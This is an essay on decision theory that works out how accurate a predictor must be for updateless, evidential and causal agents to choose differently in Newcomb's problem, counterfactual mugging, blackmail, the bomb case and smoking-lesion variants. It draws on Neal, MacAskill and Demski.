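One-boxing is the better policy in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor errs far more than 1% of the time. The accuracy required to make the rewarded choice the better policy depends on the stakes, ranging from barely better than a coin toss in some cases to less than one error in 100,000 forecasts in others.

The calculations here assume that the prediction really depends on the agent's policy. Policy-level EDT and logical UDT then give the same figures, so "UDT" will cover both. In the standard Newcomb problem, the two policies are worth hM and fM + K, so taking one box is better when

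(h − f)M > K.

With $1,000,000 and $1,000 at stake, the gap must exceed 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of agent, R must exceed 0.5005, so a predictor that is right 501 times in 1,000 is accurate enough. An EDT agent switches at the same point.

Because so little accuracy is needed, the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that somebody could stage Newcomb's problem today, using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. (He thinks the participants should take both boxes, for reasons that depend on how the predictor works.)

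The required accuracy rises with the value of the clear box, since R must exceed ½ + K/(2M). With $500,000 in the clear box, the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) works through a version with $1 in the clear box, $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time. The paper conditions on each choice and gets $8 for one box and $3 for two. With a perfect predictor, the figures are $10 and $1. The advantage of one-boxing therefore shrinks from $9 to $5, and it disappears when R falls to 0.55.

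*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the same stakes that found the switch at the same point. Its infra-Bayesian agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R), which makes h equal to R and f equal to 1 − R. The expected reward changes with p at a rate proportional to 10(2R − 1) − 1, so the agent should always take one box if R is above 0.55 and never if R is below it. At exactly 0.55, every p does equally well. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on both sides of the switch. Mixing gains nothing against this predictor, because its forecast changes linearly with p instead of jumping when p passes one half.

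Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, and they note that this left it nothing to learn. The result confirms that their program calculates the value of policies correctly, but it isn't evidence that an agent could learn that it faces such a predictor. It also doesn't favour the infra-Bayesian agent over EDT. They describe their agent as outperforming classical decision theory agents on this problem, but they acknowledge that an EDT agent also takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough, so only CDT does worse.

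### Thresholds when the agent observes first

One rule covers the cases in which the agent sees something before it chooses. Let the prize be what a favourable prediction is worth to an agent who would not make the rewarded choice. Let the sacrifice be what the rewarded choice costs when the time comes to make it. An agent with the rewarded policy wins the prize more often, by the gap h − f, but it sometimes has to make the sacrifice. Its policy is better when

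(h − f) × prize > (chance of having to make the sacrifice) × sacrifice.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a one-boxing agent leaves the $1,000 behind only if it finds the second box full, which happens with probability h. The condition for one-boxing is therefore (h − f)M > hK, so R must exceed M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than in the standard problem because the agent still takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty. An EDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both unless the predictor is perfect, so it disagrees with the UDT agent whenever the predictor's accuracy is above this threshold but less than perfect.

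The hitchhiker's calculation has the same form. If rescue is worth V and the price is C, paying is the better policy when (h − f)V > hC, or equivalently when f/h < 1 − C/V. With V at $1,000,000 and C at $1,000, paying is better as long as the driver rescues refusers less than 99.9% as often as payers. Even a driver who rarely stops can meet this condition. If he picks up 2% of payers and 1% of refusers, paying has an expected value of 0.02 × $999,000 = $19,980, and refusing has an expected value of $10,000. The driver must predict more accurately when the price is a larger fraction of V. If R is the same for both kinds of passenger, it must exceed two-thirds when C is half of V, and about 0.91 when C is 90% of V.

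In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth ½ × h × $10,000 − ½ × $100, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × f × $10,000. Paying is better when h − f exceeds 0.01, which requires R to be above 0.505.

The predictor must be much more accurate for refusing a threat to be the better policy. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer leaves alone the agents she expects to refuse, so a refuser she predicts correctly saves the $1,000 that a payer would have handed over. If she wrongly expects payment, the refuser suffers publication and loses $999,000 more than by paying. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if R exceeds about 0.999. If she is right 99% of the time, refusing loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, while paying loses 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. A UDT agent facing the 99% predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use for Newcomb's problem would therefore pay, as an EDT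 agent does.

| Case | The rewarded choice is the better policy when | Accuracy R must exceed | EDT after observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | (h − f)M > K | 0.5005 | Agrees, having observed nothing |
| Transparent Newcomb | (h − f)M > hK | 0.50025 | Takes both unless the predictor is perfect |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | (h − f)V > hC | 0.50025 | Refuses to pay unless the driver is perfect |
| Counterfactual mugging | (h − f) × $10,000 > $100 | 0.505 | Refuses to pay at every accuracy |
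| Mechanical blackmail | (h − f) × $1,000 > (1 − h) × $999,000 | 0.999 | Pays at every accuracy |

The table omits XOR blackmail because the UDT agent refuses to pay at every accuracy. The EDT agent's choice does depend on the predictor's accuracy, R. If the house is as likely as not to have termites, then given the letter, the chance of termites is R if the agent refuses and 1 − R if it pays, so an EDT agent pays when R is above 0.5005. If only one house in a hundred has termites, the EDT agent pays when R is above about 0.513.

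### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a proportion b of people take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a proportion h of them and a proportion f of the two-boxers. Its share of correct forecasts is then bh + (1 − b)(1 − f). A predictor that forecasts the more common choice for everybody can therefore be right about most people even though the gap between h and f is zero.

A poor record can also mislead, because one-boxing can have the higher expected value even when the predictor is usually wrong. Suppose 90% of people take one box, and the predictor predicts one-boxing for only 20% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers. It is right 27% of the time. Yet the expected value of one-boxing is $200,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing, because the predictor fills the opaque box twice as often for one-boxers.

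Isaac Levi objected to Newcomb's problem in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi, 1978). As Neal reports the argument, Levi took "highly reliable" to mean that the predictor is nearly always right overall. But an EDT agent needs to know how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and how often it is right about two-boxers, and the overall rate doesn't determine these. Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution.

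Neal replies that we can specify the missing numbers. He stipulates that the predictor is right with probability R about each kind of participant, so R describes its skill regardless of the mix of people it meets. He notes that Joyce has allowed the two accuracies to differ. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory already requires this information. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Jeffrey supplemented the usual payoff table with a second table of the probability of each state of the world given each act. For Newcomb's problem, the second table contains h and f.

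The reply repairs the thought experiment, but someone facing an actual predictor may still know only its overall record. Levi's objection then has real force only if nearly everyone makes the same choice. The gap is smallest when all the mistakes are about people who make the rarer choice, so it is at least 1 − e/s, where e is the overall error rate and s is the share of people who make that choice. If only 10% of people take one box and the error rate is 10%, the gap could be zero. But among the philosophers in the 2009 survey who favoured either answer, about 40% favoured one-boxing. In a population like that, a predictor with a 99% record must have a gap of at least 0.975.

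An agent may also know things about itself that make the population's figures unreliable for its own case. Neal requires that nothing the participant knows, such as having hated a decision theory course or feeling an initial pull towards one box, should change the probability of a correct prediction, given the choice. Real situations can't be expected to meet this condition exactly, so he allows the probabilities to differ slightly from R. Such differences hardly matter where the gap is 0.98 and the agent needs only 0.001. They could matter a great deal in mechanical blackmail, where an accuracy of 0.9995 favours refusing and 0.9985 favours paying.

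### The bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known objection to updateless choice uses a predictor that almost never errs. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her error rate is 1 in 10²⁴. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn of the choice.

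CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb. It reasons that if its decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, there would be no bomb, and it would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic constraint on any theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, it should choose the act that yields most.

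A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that his description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left. A real agent that does see a bomb then knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and its response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so UDT recommends Right. UDT gives the disputed advice to take Left only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, because the prediction then depends on how the agent responds to one.

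Take that version, let e be the error rate, and let the agent value its death at a loss of D dollars. A policy of taking Left when there is a bomb costs eD on average. A policy of taking Right costs (1 − e) × $100, because the agent pays whenever the predictor is right and takes an empty left-hand box when she is wrong. Taking Left is the better policy only if

eD < (1 − e) × $100.

At MacAskill's error rate, this holds unless the agent values its death at more than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the error rate must be below about 1 in 100,000. Nobody forecasts the choices of individual people with anything like that accuracy, so a UDT agent facing a realistic predictor of people takes Right, as an EDT agent does. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the policy of taking Left would cost $100,000 on average and the policy of taking Right would cost $99. (A predictor that could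 run an exact copy of a deterministic computer program might do well enough to produce the disputed advice for the program.)

This makes the case less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle. If the penalty is smaller than a bomb, the problem arises even with ordinary predictors. If the left-hand box held a $5,000 fine and the predictor erred 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left would cost $50 on average and a policy of taking Right would cost $99. A UDT agent that saw the fine would still take Left, losing $5,000 when it could have lost $100. With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, it would accept a visible fine of up to $400. Weaker predictors limit how much a UDT agent will knowingly give up, but any predictor accurate enough to favour the rewarded policy can lead it to accept some avoidable loss.

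Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem when the million is visible, and there the predictor needs hardly any accuracy for one-boxing to be the better policy. Anyone who one-boxes in that case has already rejected the principle, and the bomb only makes the consequences of rejecting it worse. Schwarz accepts the principle in the transparent case. He grants that almost all one-boxers end up with a million dollars while most two-boxers leave with $1,000, but he still considers two-boxing rational because it guarantees $1,000 more.

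Demski defends the updateless verdict in comments under MacAskill's post. He says that UDT is optimal in the sense that its policies have the highest expected utility by the prior that defines the problem. Under that prior, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a very good bet after losing it. He also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The error rate in MacAskill's story implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski insists on counting them.

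MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Going by the prior seems to mean choosing avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like, since a policy can respond to what the agent learns. This works for sandwiches because nobody has predicted the choice and the best policy matches what an updating agent would do. It doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy differs from what an updating agent would do.

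The comparison with gambling is also weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost cannot take back the bet, whereas the agent looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski has to defend carrying out the policy at that point, and the favourable odds describe the agent's position before it saw the bomb. Refusing to pay a blackmailer may be a better comparison. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that updateless theories look irrational in unlikely outcomes for the same reason that such a refusal does. The arithmetic supports this, because the condition for taking Left is the condition for refusing in mechanical blackmail with $100 in place of $1,000 and D in place of $1,000,000. People who admire someone for standing up to a threat meant for those more likely to give in have some reason to take the updateless verdict seriously, though many would still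 pay if the threat were certain death.

### Doubting the predictor

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that the predictor exists and is honest. Neal explicitly requires that participants in Newcomb's problem have strong enough evidence about the setup to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken. Nesov likewise stipulates that Omega is completely trustworthy. People would not have the same reason to trust a stranger who asked for $100 and told them a story about a coin.

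Let c be the prior probability that such a stranger is genuine. If he isn't, assume that he pays nobody, and that he always claims the coin landed tails, since he has no reason to claim anything else. A genuine stranger asks for money only half the time. A policy of paying therefore costs $100 with probability c/2 + (1 − c), and in return it raises the chance of receiving $10,000 by (c/2)(h − f). Paying is the better policy when

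c(h − f) × $10,000 > (2 − c) × $100.

If a genuine stranger predicts perfectly, c must exceed about 2%, which allows up to 49 tricksters for every genuine stranger. If he predicts with 60% accuracy, the gap is 0.2 and c must exceed about 9.5%, which allows up to nine. A UDT agent refuses to pay in a world full of tricksters, while an EDT agent refuses however common tricksters are. Tricksters who can tell which people are likely to pay make a policy of paying less worthwhile, because they will target agents who have that policy and leave the others alone.

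In the standard Newcomb problem, taking one box can be better even with far more doubt about the predictor. Suppose that if the story about the predictor is false, the contents of the opaque box are unrelated to the agent's choice. Taking one box is then better when c(h − f) exceeds 0.001. With a 99% predictor, the probability c that the story is true only has to be slightly more than 1 in 1,000. An agent who is unsure how good the predictor is can make the same calculation using its average estimate of h − f.

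In the bomb case, doubt about the setup matters more than the stipulated error rate. If D is $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 chance that a malicious person put a bomb in Left regardless of the prediction is enough to make Right the better policy, even if the predictor never errs. An error rate of 1 in 10²⁴ supports taking Left only if the agent is also almost completely sure of the rest of the story. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT, makes this point and concludes that an agent unsure of the setup should nearly always take Right.

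The same commenter works out a further difficulty with the note. If the note correctly states which box the predictor expects the agent to take, an agent could have a policy of taking the other one, so that every truthful note would make the predictor wrong. Her error rate with such agents can stay below 1 in 10²⁴ only if truthful notes are at least that rare. An agent that finds one therefore has reason to suspect that it has misunderstood its situation. The difficulty disappears if the predictor predicts only how the agent would respond to a bomb, much as the prediction in the transparent Newcomb problem concerns only the response to two full boxes.

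MacAskill anticipates a general complaint about certainty. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as evidence, and that he could restate Guaranteed Payoffs for agents that are only nearly certain. This protects his principle, but it doesn't make the advice he objects to any more likely to arise.

An agent may be unable to put a probability on the stranger's honesty. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats honesty and fraud as two possibilities without probabilities plans for the worse one, fraud, and refuses to pay. Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues illustrates the effects of such caution. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median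 shortfall against the best policy was 9.6 units, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 units and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior by 0.4. In the mugging, the cautious agent never loses $100 to a fraud, but it forgoes an average of $4,950 for each genuine offer from a perfect predictor.

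## Predictors that read traits and predictors that reproduce reasoning

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still call for different choices. Suppose each correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. One is a trait-based predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice from what people with similar traits, such as schooling and place of birth, have done. The other is a simulating predictor, which works through the agent's own reasoning to its conclusion but gets the answer backwards 23% of the time.

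An EDT agent that knows nothing else bearing on the prediction treats the two predictors alike. With either one, it values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, so it takes one box.

A logical UDT agent treats the two predictors differently. If its decision procedure returned a different output, the simulating predictor's forecast would usually be different too, so the agent calculates the same expected values as EDT and takes one box. A different output would not change the agent's schooling or birthplace, so the trait-based predictor's forecast would stay the same. If t is the chance that somebody with the agent's traits finds the opaque box full, one-boxing is worth tM and two-boxing is worth tM + K. The UDT agent therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, however accurate the trait-based predictor is.

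In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that an FDT agent would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. In one of his examples, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. In another, the predictor has painted the clear box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle to leave it behind. He argues that most ways of predicting a choice are like these, and an FDT agent would take both boxes in such cases.

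Demski replies in the comments that a problem can be Newcomb's problem in the evidential sense without being one in the functional sense, and that it isn't clear anyone should want to take one box when the predictor's methods are so crude. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. That is true of people who take one box because one-boxers end up richer, but less so of people who think their reasoning settles what the predictor will have found. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) states FDT in line with the second view, since its agents choose among outputs of their decision function, and an agent's nationality doesn't depend on that output.

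### Forecasting from categories

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged people who take Newcomb's problem seriously to describe a complete example, including why a rational agent would believe the probabilities it requires. Neal responds with an example that uses a trait-based predictor.

The predictor first sorts people into categories. Neal's example defines 16 categories using four yes-or-no facts: whether somebody was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. A trait can help predict the choice without influencing it. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about boxes, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently on average.

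The predictor then needs to know how large each category is and what share of its members take one box. People may act differently when the money is real, so Neal's predictor deceives a sample of them instead of asking what they would do. It tells them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of a certain accuracy, backs this up with false testimony, and records what they do. If the results don't allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries a lower figure on new people, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Neal concedes that there might be no such figure above 0.5005, but thinks one very likely exists, since groups of people differ in almost every other habit.

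Finally, the predictor decides how often to forecast one-boxing in each category. In Neal's two-category example, 80% of people are in category A, and 5% of them take one box. The other 20% are in category B, and 55% of them take one box. One-boxers therefore make up 15% of the population, 4% from A and 11% from B.

The obvious rule is to forecast the more common choice in each category, which means two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B. This is right about 0.11/0.15 = 73.3% of one-boxers and 0.76/0.85 = 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal wants the accuracy to be the same for both, so his predictor randomizes. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in B and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the people in A. Its accuracy is then

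(0.04 × 0.139 + 0.11) / 0.15 = 0.770 for one-boxers, and

(0.76 × 0.861) / 0.85 = 0.770 for two-boxers.

No other pair of forecasting probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy. But randomizing reduces the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from 0.63 to 0.54. An EDT agent's decision depends on this gap, so the obvious rule would have given the agent a slightly stronger reason to take one box.

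Equal accuracy can also require forecasts that look perverse. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside it does. The best equal accuracy is 94%, which the predictor reaches by forecasting one-boxing for 94% of the people in that category, even though most of them take both boxes. It does this without using any information about how people reason.

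### What the participant already knows

An EDT agent takes one box only if its choice gives it new evidence about the prediction. Neal's condition about what the participant knows is meant to ensure this, and he uses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) to show how easily the condition fails. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, has asked a philosophy graduate student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The student takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She knows that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out beforehand that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. An EDT agent in her place would take both boxes too, although the story seems to mock her for doing so.

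The two-category example gives the same result. A participant who knows they are in A, and how the predictor treats people in A, believes the box is full with probability 0.139 whatever they choose. Knowing the category screens off the choice, meaning that the choice adds no further evidence about the prediction. One-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. A participant who knows they are in B is certain of finding the million, so an EDT agent takes both boxes in either category.

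Now suppose the categories depend on something people don't know about themselves, such as a gene variant. A participant who takes one box has a 0.11/0.15 = 73.3% chance of being in B, and a participant who takes two has a 0.09/0.85 = 10.6% chance. The chances of a full box are then

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770 after taking one box, and

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230 after taking two.

Neal's condition holds exactly, and an EDT agent takes one box. He proves more generally that if a participant knows nothing about their category except its size, the probability of a correct prediction equals the predictor's overall accuracy, even if the participant knows every other detail of the method.

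People often know some of their traits but not how others who share them behave. A participant's own choice is then evidence about how common one-boxing is among people with those traits, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates the probability that such a participant should assign to a correct prediction if there are two categories of people and the predictor's accuracy is 0.7. If the categories are the same size and the participant has no idea which choice is more common in either, the probability is 0.7 after either choice. If 80% of people are in one category and 20% in the other, the probability is about 0.72 for participants in the larger category and 0.63 for those in the smaller one.

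Neal's condition is far from met when the participant starts with definite opinions about how people in each category behave. In one of his examples, a participant in the smaller category should think the prediction correct with probability 0.769 after taking one box and 0.287 after taking two. An EDT agent would still take one box, because its chance of finding a full box is 0.769 if it takes one and 0.713 if it takes two, and the difference of 0.056 is far above the 0.001 needed to favor taking one. Neal's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for EDT and CDT to disagree. The disagreement disappears only when the agent already knows so much about the prediction that its choice adds almost no information.

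Participants also have private knowledge, which Neal considers the biggest threat to his condition. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor working from church records has anticipated it. In one of his calculations, again with an accuracy of 0.7, participants who know they have a characteristic shared by only 20% of people should give the prediction a 56% chance of being correct. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that people who seem unusual are common within them.

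### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The problem of the parasite that attracts its hosts to cats is a recent variant of the smoking lesion problem. In the smoking lesion version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and whose 2014 book Neal quotes, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would enjoy smoking. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke, and CDT recommends it. EDT seems to recommend against it, because her smoking would be evidence that she is more likely to get cancer.

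Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and Susan can feel this craving (the "tickle") before she decides. If 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, she should already assign probability 0.8 to having it. Among people with the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. Smoking therefore gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so an EDT agent smokes. Feeling the craving has the same effect here as knowing one's category in Neal's example.

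In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski describes a general version of this idea, which he calls plausible but doesn't claim to have shown. If agents could take account of every input to their own decisions, EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents can't, and on this view CDT compensates by ignoring correlations that would disappear if they could. Demski tries to find a case without a tickle by imagining smoking robots that can't detect their own preferences.

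A lesion that made people smoke by affecting their decision rules instead of their desires would also seem to produce no tickle. Ahmed thinks this kind of lesion is absurd, because people with the lesion smoke more even if they haven't heard of its connection with cancer. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so a difference in decision rules couldn't explain why they smoke more. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that a rational person's choice of decision rule would not depend on a lesion.

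Neal answers with a story in which everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs. People once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated without one causing the other. Some smoked and some abstained. Researchers later discovered that the correlation now existed. A randomized trial showed that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and interviews found no difference between the desires and beliefs of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion affects how people reason, making them more likely to use a rule such as CDT that recommends smoking. This avoids Ahmed's objection because nobody in the story is ignorant of the correlation. Against Eells, Neal points out that whichever side is wrong about Newcomb's problem has stayed wrong for decades despite careful thought.

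In this story, smoking seems to be new evidence of the lesion, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining. Neal would smoke. He asks the reader to suppose they noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. Few of us would try to avoid cancer by making a decision we thought was bad. He admits that an evidentialist might abstain, and asks how they would explain away the intuition in favour of smoking. They could say that it comes from ordinary cases, where the tickle justifies smoking. Neal suspects instead that people reason causally and that the tickle defence is an after-the-fact justification. His story is so strange that intuitions about it don't settle much.

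A tickle defense may also apply to Neal's story, though Neal doesn't pursue it. An agent that knows it is using EDT already has good evidence that it lacks the lesion. If smoking would give it no further evidence, it should smoke. But then EDT and CDT users would both smoke, and their rules couldn't explain the correlation. Demski similarly objects that the original problem assumes people with the lesion smoke more, even though agents following EDT would supposedly all abstain. Neal's case therefore requires people who can't tell which rule they are following, or who don't infer from it whether they are likely to have the lesion. This isn't far-fetched, since people often find out how they reason about a problem only by reasoning about it.

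### One forecast for everybody

Neal uses the lesion as a step towards an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Participants learn that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, but not which. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if the figure is 80% and leaves them all empty if it is 20%.

Suppose a participant thinks the two possibilities equally likely and considers themselves typical. Taking one box is then evidence that one-boxers are the majority, and the probability of a full box becomes

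(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 is 0.8 given that the agent takes one box and 0.2 given that it takes both. An EDT agent therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, so it takes one. But everybody in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

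One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Neal argues that this question does not count against two-boxing here, because no one-boxer in the population is richer than any two-boxer. Ahmed and Price (2012), whom he quotes, make the one-boxers' case more formally, saying that one-boxing "has a better average return" than two-boxing. Which choice has the better average return depends on which people we average over. Suppose there are many towns, half of them with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Over all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in every town. The same reversal occurs in the two-category example, where Neal's predictor makes a separate forecast for each person.

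| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Category B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everybody | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. One-boxers are richer overall because more of them are in category B. Evidentialists and causalists can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which row someone should use if they don't know their category.

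Neal would go by the rows for A and B. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and a predictor who manages an accuracy of 0.8 there. It might be using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A participant has no idea which, or how any of these came to be connected with taking one box. But if they knew exactly how their choice was connected with the forecast, Neal thinks they would clearly see that they should take both boxes. This is so for every possible set of connections, so he concludes that they should also take both without knowing the connections. He thinks people find this harder to see than in the smoking lesion because there are so many possibilities to imagine, and that uncertainty leads them into what the psychologists Shafir and Tversky call "quasi-magical thinking". (Neal would take one box if the predictor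 simulated his thoughts, because he might then be the simulation.)

Ahmed has answered a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene explains both the choice and the forecast. Pollock holds that someone who knew which variant they had should take both boxes, so someone who doesn't know should too. Ahmed replies that the two people face different problems. An agent can treat its choice as evidence of what is in the box only until it learns its variant, so it can reasonably take one box before then and both afterwards. Assuming that this evidence is irrelevant unless it reflects a causal connection would beg the question against EDT.

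Ahmed is right that Pollock's and Neal's inference needs a further premise. A student might reason that, whether they pass or fail the exam, they would rather not have studied, and conclude that they shouldn't study. Causalists and evidentialists both reject this argument, causalists because studying helps to cause a pass, and evidentialists because studying is evidence that the student will pass. Neal's argument works if the causal explanation is correct, but the evidential explanation would rule out his argument as well as the student's. His examples appeal to intuition to support the causal explanation. The appeal is fairly strong in the impersonal problem, where the participant's choice is connected to the forecast only because both are samples of the same population's habits.

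Neal adds a practical objection. Suppose that, after the prediction, a participant has a rare chance to pay $500 to find out which variant they have. He argues that EDT would recommend buying the information and then taking both boxes whatever it showed, which seems irrational. But what EDT recommends depends on what buying the information is evidence of. If it is evidence of nothing, then with the two-category predictor, buying the information and taking both boxes is worth about $311,000, compared with $770,000 for taking one box in ignorance. An EDT agent would then refuse the information even if it were free, just as it would refuse to look into the opaque box. If buyers are instead as likely to be in category B as people who take one box, buying is worth about $500 more than taking one box in ignorance, so the EDT agent buys. Neal is therefore right that EDT gives odd advice about the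 information, though it may be the opposite of the advice he describes.

### What policy-level EDT recommends

Policy-level EDT's recommendation for a trait-based predictor depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the prior includes the sizes of Neal's two categories and how the predictor treats them, but not which category the agent is in. Suppose also that having a one-boxing policy is as strong evidence of being in category B as taking one box is. The policy of taking one box is then worth $770,000, and the policy of taking both $231,000. The agent adopts the one-boxing policy and keeps to that policy even if it later learns that it is in category A.

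If the agent's prior includes being in A, one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000, so the agent takes both boxes. Two agents with the same information about their category can therefore choose differently just because one had it in its prior and the other learned it later.

| What the agent knows | EDT | Policy-level EDT | Logical UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category unknown | One box | One box | Both |
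| Category learned after the prior | Both | One box | Both |
| Category included in the prior | Both | Both | Both |

The middle row is hard to defend. An agent that leaves $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem can at least say that the predictor filled the other box because of its policy. In the trait-based case, the predictor knew nothing about the agent's policy, so the policy did not affect the forecast. The agent knows this, and knows that it is in A, but still gives up $1,000 because most people who would do the same are in B.

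A defender of policy-level EDT could question the $770,000 figure, because it comes from people who chose without knowing their category. Very few of them will have had a policy for what to do if they found out. If "one box, whatever I learn" is a much weaker sign of being in B than ordinary one-boxing, the case for that policy is weaker too. Still, at these stakes the agent will prefer the policy if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.001.

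Policy-level EDT does better with the smoking lesion if the lesion works through a craving. The agent observes the craving, and a policy is a rule for responding to observations. People with and without the lesion may have the same policy, "smoke if I crave it", and smoke at different rates because their cravings differ. If so, having that policy is no evidence of the lesion, and a policy-level agent adopts it. When the lesion affects the decision rule, as in Neal's story, it also affects which policy people have, so policy-level EDT recommends abstaining. Choosing earlier doesn't help unless the agent can choose from a standpoint that the lesion hasn't influenced, and a lesion could be there from birth.

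Logical UDT recommends smoking in both cases and taking both boxes with Neal's predictor, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. That condition may never strictly hold, even where it seems to.

### A small change in the predictor

MacAskill objects that a trivial difference in how the prediction comes about can flip FDT's advice. He imagines a physical process, much like the lesion, that tends both to make people one-boxers and to put money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, someone fills the box instead, after examining the process and seeing that it will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, and asks why adding a person to the causal chain should matter so much.

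A logical UDT agent doesn't have to change its mind here. A person who examines a lesion is reading a trait, and would find the same lesion whatever the agent's decision procedure returned. UDT's advice changes only if that person works out what the procedure returns.

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. It is a series of cases in which the physical process gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a predictor that reasons through the problem. FDT recommends taking both boxes in the first case and one box in the last, so its advice must change between two neighbouring cases that are almost physically identical.

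Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a slight change can reverse their order. CDT does the same when an agent is unsure about a problem's causal structure and the agent's probabilities shift a little. He also suggests that dependence on the agent's reasoning can be partial.

A mixed predictor makes this reply precise. Suppose that it reproduces the agent's reasoning perfectly in a share q of cases and reads traits in the rest, and that the agent can't tell which it has done. Let t again be the chance of a full box when it reads traits. For a logical UDT agent,

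one-boxing is worth qM + (1 − q)tM, and

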